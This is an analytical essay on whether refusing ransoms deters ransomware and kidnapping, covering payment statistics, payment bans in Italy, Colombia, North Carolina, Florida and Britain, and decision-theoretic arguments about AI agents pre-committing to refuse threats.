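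Cowbell, an American cyber insurer, saw ransomware attacks rise by 45% in 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Cyber Ransom Attacks Up, but Payments Headed Down on Better Preparedness* (2026). Its records do not depend on what gangs claim, though some of the increase could have come from having more customers. TechNadu's *Kaspersky 2026 Ransomware Report Details Shifting Threats* instead describes attacks as declining, based on the share of organisations affected. A measure that looks for file-locking software could miss attacks that only copy files. Attacks have probably increased, though by less than leak sites suggest.

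### Low costs and large payments

An attacker breaks even when the payment rate equals the cost of an attack divided by the ransom. If attacks are cheap, a payment rate of 20% may still be far above that level.

Many gangs buy access to victims' networks from brokers who specialise in breaking in. Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) cites an average access price of $1,427 in early 2023 and $439 in early 2026. The median ransom Chainalysis traced in 2025 was $59,556. Even if an attack cost ten times the 2026 access price, a gang that received the median ransom from each payer would break even when about 7% of victims paid.

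Low costs explain why attacks remain profitable, but the glut of stolen logins better explains why they increased, because it put more victims within reach. The glut also pushed down the price of logins, though a saving of $1,000 is too small beside a $60,000 ransom to account for the increase.

Attackers can also make up for a low payment rate by reaching more victims. The gang Cl0p buys a flaw, still unknown to the maker, in widely used business software, copies data from as many users as it can, and demands money from each. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates the results of five such campaigns. The table's last column is the product of Coveware's figures.

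| Software attacked | Organisations affected | Share who paid | Number who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | Over 100 | Close to 25% | About 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100–150 | Close to 20% | 20–30 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | About 2.5% | 50–75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | None among Coveware's clients | – |
| Oracle E-Business Suite, 2025 | Hundreds | Among the lowest | – |

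MOVEit probably had the most payers of any campaign in the series, although its payment rate was only a tenth of the first campaign's. Widespread refusal did not clearly reduce the number of payers until 2024. Coveware, however, presents the series as a steady decline in the value of these attacks.

Gangs could also earn as much as before by getting larger payments from fewer victims. Total payments would then hold steady while the typical payment grew, and Chainalysis's figures for 2025 fit this pattern. The total it recorded peaked at $1.25 billion in 2023, according to Campus Technology's *Attackers Change Tactics as Ransomware Payoffs Decline* (2025), then fell to $892 million in 2024 and $820 million in 2025. Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to reach about $900 million as it identifies more payments, which would leave no decline in that year. The median payment in 2025 was more than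 four times as large as in 2024.

Coveware's figures show that the payment rate alone is a poor guide to attackers' income. Multiplying the rate by the average payment gives the average amount attackers received per client, including clients who paid nothing.

| Quarter | Payment rate | Average payment | Average received per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 23% | $377,000 | $87,000 |
| Q4 2025 | 20% | $592,000 | $118,000 |
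| Q1 2026 | 23% | $680,000 | $156,000 |
| Q2 2026 | Under 20% | $1,881,000 | Under $376,000 |

The payment rate was the same in the first and third of these quarters, but attackers received 80% more per client. A few large payments produced much of the increase. In the second quarter of 2026, the Silent Ransom group extorted law firms over confidential client records, sometimes by sending people posing as IT staff into the firms' offices. The median payment halved to $150,000 in the same quarter, so the typical attacker did not share in the increase.

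Broader figures also suggest that most attackers earn less per attack. Chainalysis's total fell by 8% in 2025 while claimed attacks rose by 50%, so the amount received per claimed attack fell by 39%, or by a third if the total is revised to $900 million. Sophos found that the median payment fell from $1 million to $769,000, although Help Net Security's *Enterprise ransom demands nearly double with median hitting $2 million* (2026) reports that it rose to $1.54 million among large enterprises. Large payments therefore help explain why the total has held up, but not why so many smaller attackers keep attacking.

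### New groups, data theft and other income

Police action may have increased the number of gangs by breaking up the largest ones. If this caused the rise in attacks, attacks should dip after a takedown and then recover, with more coming from small groups. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026) reports that the security company Nord Security sees this pattern. Nord Security says action against LockBit, BlackCat and RansomHub held attacks down during 2025, and the market has since recovered. CyberMaxx's *CISO Perspective Inside the Q1 2026 Ransomware Research Report* counts about 1,500 attacks in each of the middle two quarters of 2025 and 2,406 in the last, which fits a dip and recovery. But 2025 still set a record for claimed attacks, so any lull was short.

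Ransomware activity has spread across more groups. Check Point counted 117 groups with at least one victim in the third quarter of 2026, up from 91 in the second, and the ten largest accounted for 49% of victims, down from 71% in the first quarter. Some of this may be relabelling, since a criminal who changes gangs or invents a new name adds a group without adding any attacks. By Comparitech's count, the two largest groups, Qilin and The Gentlemen, each claimed about 25% more attacks than in the previous quarter, so new groups alone don't explain why attacks have not fallen.

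Those two gangs also show how competition for attackers can offset victims' refusal to pay. According to Nord Security, the founder of The Gentlemen had led a crew that carried out attacks for Qilin, and left after a dispute over money. He lured former colleagues by letting them keep 90% of each ransom instead of the usual 70% to 80%. An attacker who used to keep 75% would earn a fifth more per ransom, enough to offset a fall in the payment rate from 24% to 20%.

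Stealing data without locking any systems takes less work, so one group can attack many victims at once. VPNCentral's *Google warns ransomware actors are shifting tactics as profits fall* reports that Google found suspected data theft in 77% of the ransomware intrusions it analysed in 2025, up from 57% in 2024. Coveware thinks that attacks based only on theft persist because they cost so little that attackers can accept a low payment rate. As these attacks become more common, they also lower the average payment rate.

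The evidence is mixed on whether more gangs have gone back to locking systems, as Coveware predicted early in 2026 and as they should have if they simply chose the method that made the most money. The share of Coveware's cases involving Akira, which locks systems and gets paid more often than most gangs, fell from 34% in the third quarter of 2025 to 8% in the second quarter of 2026, when two kinds of data thief were the most common attackers. But Sophos found that the share of attacks in which criminals encrypted data rose from 50% to 56%.

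Ransom is probably still the main motive for attacks, though attackers might also continue because they earn money in other ways, such as selling stolen data or access to a network. If they relied on that income, they would have less reason to press reluctant victims, but the incident response firm Arete told Chainalysis that some gangs have become more aggressive, contacting their victims' employees and customers. Brokers who sell access received at least $14 million in 2025, less than 2% of the ransom total, and nobody seems to have a reliable figure for sales of stolen data.

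### Would attacks have risen more if victims had kept paying?

Attacks can rise even if refusing to pay prevents many of them. Suppose that easier access would have doubled the number of attacks in 2025 if victims had paid as often as before, but refusals prevented a quarter of those attacks. Attacks would then have risen by 50%, the same as the increase in claims. They would also have risen by 50% if easier access had added only half as many attacks and refusals had prevented none, so it is impossible to tell from the annual totals alone which of these happened.

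The payment rate can also fall because attacks have increased. If gangs attack 1,000 firms and 300 pay, the rate is 30%. If they then add 1,000 quick thefts of less valuable data and 100 of those victims pay, the rate drops to 20%, even though the gangs collect 400 ransoms instead of 300 and no victim has become more willing to refuse. The MOVEit campaign, with thousands of victims and few payers, would have lowered any average that included it in the same way.

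If refusing to pay deters gangs only when it pushes their income below their costs, unprofitable gangs should quit and profitable ones should carry on. If refusal has no effect, both groups should be equally likely to quit. Testing this would require figures for individual gangs' costs and income, which police might find on seized servers, and a count of attacks that does not depend on who paid, such as insurance claims per 1,000 policyholders. A sudden change in payments in one country or industry would allow an even better test.

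Experts disagree about whether costly attacks are disappearing, although these should be the first to go. Corsin Camichel, the founder of eCrime.ch, which tracks gangs' claims, sees fewer large intrusions and more attacks on small and medium-sized firms. In *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025), Coveware expected thinner profits to push gangs towards large companies, where a bigger ransom could justify a more expensive attack. It cites the Medusa gang, which offered a BBC employee 15% of any ransom in return for access through his work computer. Either response could help a gang stay profitable.

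Cl0p's campaigns come closest to a direct test of whether there is a threshold, because each needed a new software flaw, and the first reportedly cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Cl0p attacked Oracle's customers in 2025 even though none of Coveware's clients had paid after the Cleo campaign. This seems to be evidence against a threshold, but Cl0p had some reason to expect better results from the Oracle campaign, because the data were more sensitive and victims often could not work out what was missing. Most of the Oracle victims also refused to pay. Cl0p then claimed only one attack in the second quarter of 2026 but 48 in the third. If it bought another expensive flaw for those 48, the case for a threshold is weaker, but if it switched to something cheaper, the refusals may have had some effect.

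## Laws that forbid victims to pay

A payment ban is a law that forbids some or all victims to pay a ransom. It is meant to make a victim's promise to refuse credible, because breaking that promise after an attack becomes impossible or too damaging for the victim. A ban can also change the behaviour of many victims at once, so it could be a better test of whether refusal reduces attacks than the gradual fall in ransomware payments.

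### Italy's law of 1991

Between the late 1960s and the mid-1990s, gangs in Italy kidnapped hundreds of people for ransom. *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta* (Barbieri and Mete, 2021) attributes about two thirds of the cases since 1972 to gangs from Calabria, in the far south, most of them presumably part of the ’Ndrangheta, the region's mafia. These gangs often seized people in the rich north and held them in the Aspromonte mountains, more than a thousand kilometres away.

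In March 1991 a new law required magistrates to freeze the assets of a hostage's family, which had previously been optional. It also restricted insurance against kidnapping, according to *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012). The law punished go-betweens, and anyone who withheld information that could identify the kidnappers risked up to three years in prison. Magistrates could still authorise a payment, but only to help catch the kidnappers.

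Kidnappers took Cesare Casella in Pavia in January 1988 and at first demanded eight billion lire, worth about eight million euros in 2021. His family paid one billion that August, but the gang called this a first instalment and asked for more. A magistrate then froze the relatives' bank accounts, and attempts to pay a second ransom failed. On Christmas Eve 1989, armed officers ambushed the men who came to collect the money and captured one of them. Casella got free five weeks later, after 743 days in captivity.

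### Did the freeze reduce kidnapping?

Most of the decline in kidnappings happened before the law, although official figures in The Irish Times' *The ransom option* seem to show that the law worked. Those figures record 631 people kidnapped between 1969 and 1991, and only 38 in the years between the law and the article. Barbieri and Mete count an average of 46 kidnappings a year from 1974 to 1984 and ten a year from 1985 to 1994.

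*What is Old is New Again* (Lesmes and Liska, 2024), a comparison of kidnapping and ransomware policy for the security company Recorded Future, gives yearly figures from the same data. Kidnappings peaked at 73 in 1977 and had fallen below ten by 1990. They rose to 12 in 1991, returned to the 1990 level the next year, rose again in 1993 and tapered off after 1994. When a country has about ten kidnappings a year, chance alone will often move the total by three in either direction, so we can't tell from the changes around 1991 whether the law hastened the end of a crime that was already disappearing.

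Barbieri and Mete consider the law a weak explanation and give more weight to politics and policing. Television had turned the last long kidnappings into national dramas, and a weakening government feared the voters' reaction. Police killed four men at Luino before they could carry out a planned abduction. Convicted kidnappers lost prison privileges unless they collaborated with the authorities, and police got better at identifying gangs during ransom calls. Some gangs had also moved into the cocaine trade, which was more profitable and less risky.

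Besides freezing assets, the law allowed the interior ministry to set up joint police units under the magistrate in charge of each case, after rivalry between two forces had endangered officers during the Casella ambush. Even a sudden fall in kidnappings in 1991 would therefore not have shown that the freeze caused it.

Nieddu, Salvi and colleagues (1998) were Italian senators who wanted to keep the freeze. In *Nuove norme in materia di sequestro di persona a scopo di estorsione*, a bill to amend the law, they conceded that the hard line alone could not explain the decline but argued that it had contributed. They added that families had at least been able to use the freeze to resist rising demands. This is plausible, since a family whose accounts are frozen can truthfully say, like the clients of kidnap insurers, that it is struggling to raise the money.

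### How families and kidnappers adapted

Giuseppe Soffiantini, a textile manufacturer, was kidnapped while the freeze was in force. His captors held him for 237 days, cut off part of both his ears and demanded ten billion lire. They received five billion, according to The Independent's *Hostage freed*. His case and others led one speaker in an Italian parliamentary debate, published by the Camera dei deputati, to accuse the state of freezing families' assets while secretly bargaining with criminals.

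Barbieri and Mete think the accusation was at least partly right. In their account, officials had long used covert funds and intermediaries to free hostages and probably continued to do so after 1991. More evidence of payments emerged in the 1990s than before, perhaps because secret transfers had become harder to hide from the press. They suggest that the ministry closed these channels only once the gangs were already giving up kidnapping. If so, kidnappers never faced the complete refusal to pay that the law seemed to require, so Italy's experience is a poor test of what such a refusal would do.

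Families also got around the freeze. Some asked friends to raise the money, and others did not report the kidnapping. Nieddu and his colleagues reported that families relied on professional mediators, who often moved in the same circles as the kidnappers and were sometimes their accomplices. The senators pointed out that such mediators were already taking over negotiations before 1991. But the law gave families another reason to avoid the police, whose help they might have needed.

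Unreported kidnappings also distort the statistics. If families hid more cases after 1991, recorded kidnappings would have fallen even if the real number had not. Long abductions of well-known businessmen were hard to hide, so this bias probably affects short kidnappings most.

Detotto and colleagues studied how such a law affects the length of captivity. In their model, the kidnapper decides each day whether to accept the family's offer, give up or hold the hostage for another day. The offer, R, rises by z each day. If punishment after a payment is ignored, he keeps holding the hostage as long as

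ψ(R + z) − χ > R

where χ is the expected cost of another day. The factor ψ is slightly below 1, because the hostage may escape or die, the police may arrive, and money tomorrow is worth less than money today.

Suppose that ψ is 0.99, another day costs the kidnapper $1,000, and the family first offers $50,000.

| Effect of the freeze | First offer | Daily increase | Length of captivity | Ransom |
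|---|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze | $50,000 | $5,000 | 69 days | $395,000 |
| The offer grows more slowly | $50,000 | $2,000 | 24 days | $98,000 |
| The family starts with nothing | $0 | $5,000 | 79 days | $395,000 |

In the model, freezing a family's assets can shorten some kidnappings and lengthen others. If the freeze stops the family's offer from growing, the kidnapper gains nothing by waiting and settles early for less. If it only removes the money the family has at hand, he waits longer for the same ransom.

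This seems to have happened in Sardinia. Detotto and colleagues examined 134 kidnappings there between 1960 and 2010 in which the victim survived. After 1991, some were "express" kidnappings that ended within days and others lasted about 200 days on average, with few in between. In a simple comparison, the law had no significant effect on duration. After adjusting for a long-term trend towards longer kidnappings, they found that a hostage taken under the law was about three times as likely to be released or otherwise get free on any given day.

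That estimate is fragile. Only about 17 of the 134 kidnappings came after the law, and the reported margin of error runs from a slight effect to an eightfold one. It also depends on the assumption that kidnappings would have kept getting longer without the law. The separate finding that the law encouraged express kidnappings is even weaker, because the reported effect is so close to zero that it has no practical meaning.

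The bill proposed by Nieddu and colleagues would have let relatives ask a judge to release money when the hostage's life was in danger, provided that they named their go-betweens. The judge would have had to refuse if the kidnappers had injured the hostage. This would have removed the gain from mutilating a hostage such as Soffiantini. But it would also have left the families of the most brutally treated hostages with no legal way to pay, and governments find such a rule hard to keep when a case arises.

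The senators opposed life sentences for kidnapping because a gang facing the same punishment for kidnapping and murder would have a reason to kill the hostage, who was usually the most dangerous witness. *Evidence of marginal deterrence* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2015) found support for this argument in Italian cases from 1960 to 2012. Hostage deaths became more common when the penalty for kidnapping rose, and less common after the penalty for killing a hostage rose too. A study of how the freeze affected hostages' safety would have to account for these changes in penalties.

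### Colombia's ban

Colombia copied the Italian law when it had more than five kidnappings a day, the highest rate in the world. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Colombians Hope Bill Will Take Kidnaping Trade Hostage*, the Free Country foundation collected over a million signatures for the bill. Besides freezing families' assets, the bill raised the maximum sentence for kidnapping from 25 to 60 years and punished anyone who failed to report an abduction. The last measure was meant to stop families from evading the law by not reporting kidnappings, as Italian families were doing.

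According to Lesmes and Liska, Colombia's ban on ransom payments became law in 1993, but a high court soon struck it down because it infringed the rights of victims' families. Kidnapping by the FARC guerrillas was then approaching its peak, and a tribunal later identified about 21,000 victims between 1993 and 2012. These kidnappings are not evidence that payment bans fail, because the ban did not last long enough to show whether it would have deterred anyone.

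The government later pressured companies instead. In 2011 guerrillas kidnapped 23 employees of the Canadian energy company Talisman, which reportedly agreed to pay about $2.6 million. The government threatened to restrict the business of any multinational that paid a ransom. A company that wants to keep operating in a country has more to lose from such a threat than a family trying to save a relative, and a court may be less willing to protect the company. But if the company obeys, its employees suffer the consequences.

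### North Carolina and Florida

Bans on ransomware payments are easier to defend than bans on paying kidnappers, because in most attacks a ban sacrifices some victims' money and data to protect other people's. The exceptions are attacks that endanger people, such as those on hospitals or emergency services.

In November 2021 North Carolina became the first American state to forbid public bodies to pay ransomware gangs. The Record's *An inside look into states' efforts to ban gov't ransomware payments* (2022) explains that the law covers state agencies, cities, counties, schools and public colleges, with no exceptions. These bodies may not communicate with the attackers either, and must report an attack immediately to the state's technology department. A task force that includes the National Guard helps them recover. In 2022 Florida also forbade its public bodies to pay "or otherwise comply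 with a ransom demand", and required them to report an attack within 12 hours.

The ban on communication makes secret deals riskier, but it also stops a school from asking the gang for a sample of the stolen data or keeping it talking while staff restore the systems. Florida's rule, at least as quoted, bans only paying or complying with a demand.

Early figures do not show whether North Carolina's ban worked. Government Technology's *Experts Remain Divided on N.C. Ransomware Payment Ban* (2022) lists ten public bodies hit by ransomware in the first half of 2022, none of which paid. It reports more attacks on public bodies in 2022 than in 2021, but fewer than the 2020 peak of 17. That comparison seems to be between part of 2022 and all of 2020, and ten attacks in six months is a faster rate than 17 in a year.

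The law introduced a duty to report attacks along with the ban, so recorded attacks could have risen because a larger share were reported. A sound evaluation would need counts collected in the same way before and after the ban, both in North Carolina and in similar states without a ban. With ten to twenty attacks a year, even a reduction of a third would be hard to distinguish from chance.

Skertic's doctoral thesis, *Cybersecurity Legislation and Ransomware Attacks in the United States, 2015-2019* (2021), made this kind of comparison for earlier state laws. It found no link between laws on security training and the number of attacks on state and local institutions. There were fewer attacks in states whose laws held institutions responsible for data breaches, often by making them disclose their failures. States that pass such laws may also take security more seriously in other ways, so the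 link may not be causal. If it is, requiring disclosure could reduce attacks without a ban on payments.

Ransomware specialists were mostly sceptical of the two bans. John Stark, who teaches at Duke University's law school, doubted that attackers know the laws of individual states. Brett Callow, of the security company Emsisoft, argued that gangs would do better to keep attacking states with bans, because if they stopped, more states would adopt bans. But a gang acting alone has little reason to do this, because it alone would spend effort on victims who don't pay, while every other gang would share the benefit of discouraging new bans. Gangs that can't trust one another to share a ransom also seem unlikely to coordinate such attacks.

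Liska called the bans "all stick and no carrot" because they forbid payment without giving small towns the money to protect themselves. His data showed that public bodies were already among the victims least likely to pay. Because they seldom pay anyway, a ban does little harm but also gives attackers little new reason to stay away.

### The British plan

On December 3, 2026, the British government announced a much wider ban. According to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, the ban will cover the whole public sector, including hospitals, schools and councils, as well as providers of critical national infrastructure such as power stations and transport hubs. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* cites a BBC report that the ban will also apply when attackers have only stolen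 data.

Medium and large businesses outside the ban can still pay, but they will have to report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it and tell the authorities if they pay a ransom, according to Eastern Eye. The government says banning payments by all private companies would be disproportionate.

The government consulted on the ban in January 2025. Mondaq's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy* reports that 72% of respondents supported it and 60% thought it would deter attacks on the organisations it covered. These were opinions about a policy that nobody had yet tried on this scale. The National Cyber Security Centre's *UK to lead crackdown on cyber criminals with ransomware measures* describes a further proposal, from July 2025, to make businesses outside the ban notify the government before they paid. Officials could then have warned them if paying would break existing law because the gang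 was under sanctions. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the December announcement did not mention this requirement.

The announcement gave no start date for the ban and did not explain how the government would enforce it. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, was due to present the measures in a National Cyber Action Plan later in December, and the ban is to be part of a National Security Bill. Neither the plan nor the bill's text appears to have been published yet.

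The government argues that criminals will stop attacking essential services if they cannot profit from them. Central government already refuses to pay, and many other public bodies have similar policies. A law would make the refusal more credible, because a hospital manager can more easily abandon a policy in an emergency than break the law. It would also treat all public bodies alike, so attackers would no longer need to guess which council might give in.

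### Would gangs look elsewhere?

In early 2025 the defence institute RUSI held a workshop on the proposal with 38 security specialists, insurers, lawyers and officials. Some doubted that the ban would reduce attacks much, because most attackers are opportunists who do not target Britain in particular. They also expected little effect on gangs' income, since British victims probably make up less than a tenth of the world total.

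A rough calculation suggests that a partial British ban on ransom payments would barely reduce a gang's income. If 5% of a gang's victims are British and the ban covers a fifth of those, it affects 1% of the gang's victims. Even if those victims used to pay as often as others and now never pay, the gang loses only about 1% of its ransoms, which is too little to make it close.

The argument about opportunism is less convincing, because breaking into a network and extorting its owner are separate steps. A gang may buy a stolen login without caring whose it is, but it learns the victim's identity before it spends days copying files and preparing a demand. If the victim is a British school that cannot legally pay, the gang can drop it and move on to another victim. The ban could protect schools from extortion without stopping the initial break-ins. A ban would work best against gangs that choose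 carefully among many victims, and hardly at all against those that lock systems automatically.

Gangs that stop attacking public bodies may attack organisations outside the ban instead. James Neilson, an executive at the security company OPSWAT, expects this. He has a commercial interest in the prediction because his company sells protection to such organisations, but it also fits the guerrillas' shift from officials to company executives in Argentina.

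Suppliers are a likely target. In June 2024 an attack on Synnovis, which runs medical tests for London hospitals, delayed thousands of appointments and procedures. A gang that can no longer collect from a hospital might disrupt it through a supplier that is still allowed to pay. Respondents to the consultation disagreed about whether to extend the ban to supply chains, and the government did not decide the question in its response. Including suppliers would extend the ban far into the private sector, but hospitals would otherwise remain exposed to extortion they cannot control.

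### How much a ban must deter

A ban harms victims who would otherwise have paid, so it has to prevent enough attacks to offset that harm. Suppose, as in the earlier example of the firm, that an organisation that needs the key loses 40 if it pays and 100 if it cannot pay. Suppose also that organisations with good backups would refuse to pay even without a ban, and lose 30 each. The table shows how far attacks on the covered organisations must fall before they are better off as a group.

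| Share that would pay without a ban | Average loss per attack without a ban | Average loss per attack with a ban | Fall in attacks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 | 65 | 46% |
| 20% | 32 | 44 | 27% |
| 5% | 30.5 | 33.5 | 9% |

A ban on ransom payments could deter more attacks if more organisations would otherwise have paid, because it removes more of the money that attracts attackers. But it also does more harm to the organisations that are still attacked, so it must deter more attacks to be worthwhile.

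Help with recovery can greatly reduce the fall needed. If the government cut the loss of an organisation that needs the key and cannot pay from 100 to 60, the figure in the middle row would drop from 27% to 11%. The British announcement included £90 million for cyber security, but this is meant for small and medium-sized businesses, and the ban is likely to cover few of them. Hospitals and councils will need their own funds for backups and emergency staff.

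If some attacks shift to organisations the ban doesn't cover, the ban must reduce attacks on covered organisations even further to be worthwhile. Suppose there are 100 attacks a year in the middle row and the ban reduces them to 60. The covered organisations then lose 2,640 a year instead of 3,200, a saving of 560. But if 20 of the 40 attacks they avoid hit private firms instead, at an average loss of 32 each, those firms lose 640, and the country as a whole is 80 a year worse off.

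The example counts all losses as money, which is hardest to defend for hospitals. The National Cyber Security Centre reports that one NHS organisation identified a ransomware attack as a factor in a patient's death. No ban was in force then, and paying for a decryption key does not restore systems at once, so it is unclear how many such deaths a payment could prevent. A ban on paying criminals to delete stolen data is easier to justify, because victims lose only an unreliable promise of deletion.

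### Emergencies and concealed payments

Ron Pierce, who runs an IT consulting firm in North Carolina, predicted that officials would break the state's ban on ransom payments if an attack disabled an emergency call centre. Attackers who agree with him will ignore the ban and look for similar targets. A bill in Pennsylvania would have allowed public bodies to pay if the governor declared a disaster. Such an exception may save lives, but gangs can also learn from it how much damage they must do before a public body can pay.

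Eastern Eye reports that British organisations that break the ban could face fines or other sanctions. In the example, paying saves the victim 60, so an organisation that thinks only of its own losses will obey only if

dF > 60

where F is the fine and d is the chance that the authorities discover the payment. If they discover half of all secret payments, the fine must be above 120, more than the organisation would lose by refusing. The fine would also come out of the budget for patients or pupils, which a minister may be reluctant to cut just after an attack. Penalties for the managers who approve a payment would avoid this problem, though they would also give those managers a stronger reason to hide it.

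A ban on payment could create a new form of repeat extortion against victims who pay in secret. Liska describes a school that pays through an incident response firm, so that its accounts show only the firm's fee. The gang keeps the transaction record and the chat, and can demand more money for not revealing that the school broke the law. Attackers who want future victims to pay might hesitate to do this, since it would warn those victims against paying in secret.

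Concealment also deprives the police of information. Lesmes and Liska argue that bans lead some victims to turn to private negotiators and stop reporting attacks, so governments know less about the size of the problem. They present mandatory reporting as a middle way that lets victims pay but records who was attacked and how much they paid.

Since May 2025, Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 has required businesses with an annual turnover above A$3 million to report ransom payments within 72 hours, but it does not forbid them to pay. A business there can therefore report a payment without admitting that it broke the law, as a British hospital would have to do under a payment ban. Reporting alone does not make a victim's refusal to pay any more credible, so it can reduce attacks only indirectly, for example by helping the police find gangs or by making managers spend more on security.

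Britain intends to ban payments by some organisations and use reporting for others. If it starts collecting reports from public bodies and private firms in the same way, well before the ban takes effect, researchers could compare how attacks on the two groups change. They would have to check for displacement, because attacks that moved from hospitals to private firms would make the ban look about twice as effective as it was.

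## Committing an agent to an answer before any threat is made

A payment ban makes refusal credible by punishing victims who pay. A person or organisation that uses an AI agent can instead fix the agent's answer in advance. An AI agent is an AI system that acts over many steps on behalf of someone, called its principal, using tools and sometimes money. The principal could build an agent that has no means of paying a threatener, or one that always follows the same rule when threatened.

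A threatener might also be able to learn an agent's answer before making the threat. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* suggests that sufficiently advanced AIs could verify one another's decision procedures, for example by checking source code. Human victims rely on reputation, which takes time to build and deters only attackers who hear about it. An agent whose code shows it will refuse could deter a threatener it had never met, and it would still refuse in the last encounter, when a victim who had only been protecting a reputation would give in.

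Today's agents are less transparent than this. They run on language models, whose code reveals little about how they will answer and whose answers can vary from one run to the next. A threatener with a copy of the agent could test it many times but would get only an estimate of how often it pays.

### Blackmail by someone who predicts the answer

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe a blackmailer who has information that would incriminate both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. Publication would cost each of them $1 million, so she runs the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Her predictions are perfect.

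| | Victim who would pay | Victim who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the demand arrives | $1,000 | $1 million |
| Chance that the demand arrives | 100% | 0% |
| Average loss | $1,000 | $0 |

Once the demand arrives, the victim's best act is to pay, because $1,000 is less than $1 million. But if he chooses a policy before any demand arrives, the best one is to refuse, because the blackmailer leaves alone victims who would refuse.

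Causal decision theory and evidential decision theory, two standard theories of rational choice, both recommend paying once the program is running. Causal decision theory recommends the act that would cause the best outcome, and evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news. Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that would lead to the best outcome. The blackmailer's prediction also depends on that procedure, so if the procedure leads to refusal, she predicts this and never runs the program.

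The disagreement between the theories matters less to someone designing an agent, who can choose its policy before any threat is made. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that followers of the two rivals to functional decision theory would pay for the chance to commit themselves to refusing. The theories disagree only about a victim who receives a demand without having made that commitment. A follower of functional decision theory would still refuse, and would lose $1 million if the blackmailer had made a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this looks odd, but argue that agents who reason this way do better on average because they receive fewer demands.

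Their other blackmail example contains no threat. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1 million. A perfect predictor who knows the truth writes to ask her for $1,000. The letter says he sent it only if there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. Paying would therefore indicate that she has no termites, although it cannot remove any.

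If 1% of houses have termites, a homeowner who would pay loses $10,990 on average, and one who would refuse loses $10,000. Evidential decision theory recommends paying, so anyone who can predict its followers well enough can take their money by making payment a sign of good news. The other two theories recommend refusing.

### How accurate the prediction must be

In the first example, suppose the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability ε. If R is the demand and L the harm she threatens, a payer loses R and a refuser loses εL on average. Refusing is better only if

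ε < R/L.

Here R/L is 0.1%. If the blackmailer is wrong about 0.09% of refusers, a refuser loses $900 on average, less than the $1,000 a payer loses. At 0.11% he loses $1,100, and functional decision theory recommends paying. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.011%, apparently by mistake, since the average loss would then be only $110.)

For the firm in the earlier example, R/L was 40%, so refusing could be worthwhile even if attackers made far more mistakes. Refusing a small demand backed by an enormous threat is much harder to justify on these grounds, because even rare mistakes by attackers cost more than paying.

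A blackmailer can exploit an agent that makes this calculation for each threat. If she is wrong about 1% of refusers, refusing costs the agent $10,000 on average, so it will pay any smaller demand. If she is wrong about 2%, she can demand almost $20,000. Like the kidnapper in Selten's game, she profits from being a little unreliable, and her mistakes do her no harm as long as everyone pays. An agent that refused regardless of her error rate would give her no reason to be careless.

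### The argument for refusing every threat

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) suggests that an advanced AI could publicly change its own goals so that giving in to blackmail would count as a large loss. Blackmailers who believed it would never pay would probably leave it alone. The argument for such a policy needs several premises:

1. The threatener gains only if the agent gives in.
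2. He can predict whether it will give in.
3. He decides whether to threaten after the agent has fixed its policy, and he takes that policy into account.
4. The agent can tell threats from other demands.
5. The threats that still come do less damage than the agent would suffer if it were known to pay.

If all five are true, the agent should refuse every threat. But threateners do not always need a concession, as in the earlier cases of kidnappers who wanted publicity or a killing.

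A threatener can wrongly predict that an agent will pay, even when the agent has a firm policy of refusing. If he cannot inspect the agent, he has to judge it by similar ones. If 95% of the agents built on the same language model pay, he will probably threaten the other 5% too. Those agents then suffer the harm without deterring anyone, like the few firms that refused while most firms around them paid.

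The threatener may also have committed first, for example by releasing a program that threatens everyone it reaches and carries out the threat against anyone who refuses, without predicting who will pay. Refusing cannot deter the program, so an agent that faces it once does better to pay. But the program's builder hopes to make money, and if he watches how many victims pay, refusing may discourage him from releasing another one. One more refusal will make little difference if he needs only a few payers to break even, as many ransomware gangs seem to.

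It is also hard to tell which demands are threats. Suppose a supplier's agent says it will stop deliveries unless the price rises by 20%. This is an ordinary offer if the supplier can sell the goods elsewhere at the higher price. It is extortion if stopping would lose the supplier money and the agent says it will stop only to force the buyer to pay. To tell which it is, the buyer's agent would have to know what the supplier would have done if it could not make a demand, and the supplier has good reason to hide this.

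A lenient rule would encourage threateners to describe their demands as offers, but a strict one could forbid useful payments. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* describes, for example, an AI that never gives in to blackmail but still wants to bribe some of its enemies to become allies.

### Commitment races

A threatener does better to make no threat if the victim is already committed to refusing whatever happens. But if the threatener first commits to carrying out the threat regardless, the victim does better to pay, so each side wants to commit before the other. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this pressure could make agents commit too soon, with disastrous results.

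He compares it to Chicken, a game in which two drivers race towards each other and each can dare or swerve. The table lists driver A's payoff first and uses payoffs from *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026).

| | B dares | B swerves |
|---|---|---|
| A dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| A swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

If A visibly throws out his steering wheel, B does best to swerve, and A gets 5. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash. In extortion, the crash corresponds to the victim refusing the demand and the threatener carrying out the threat.

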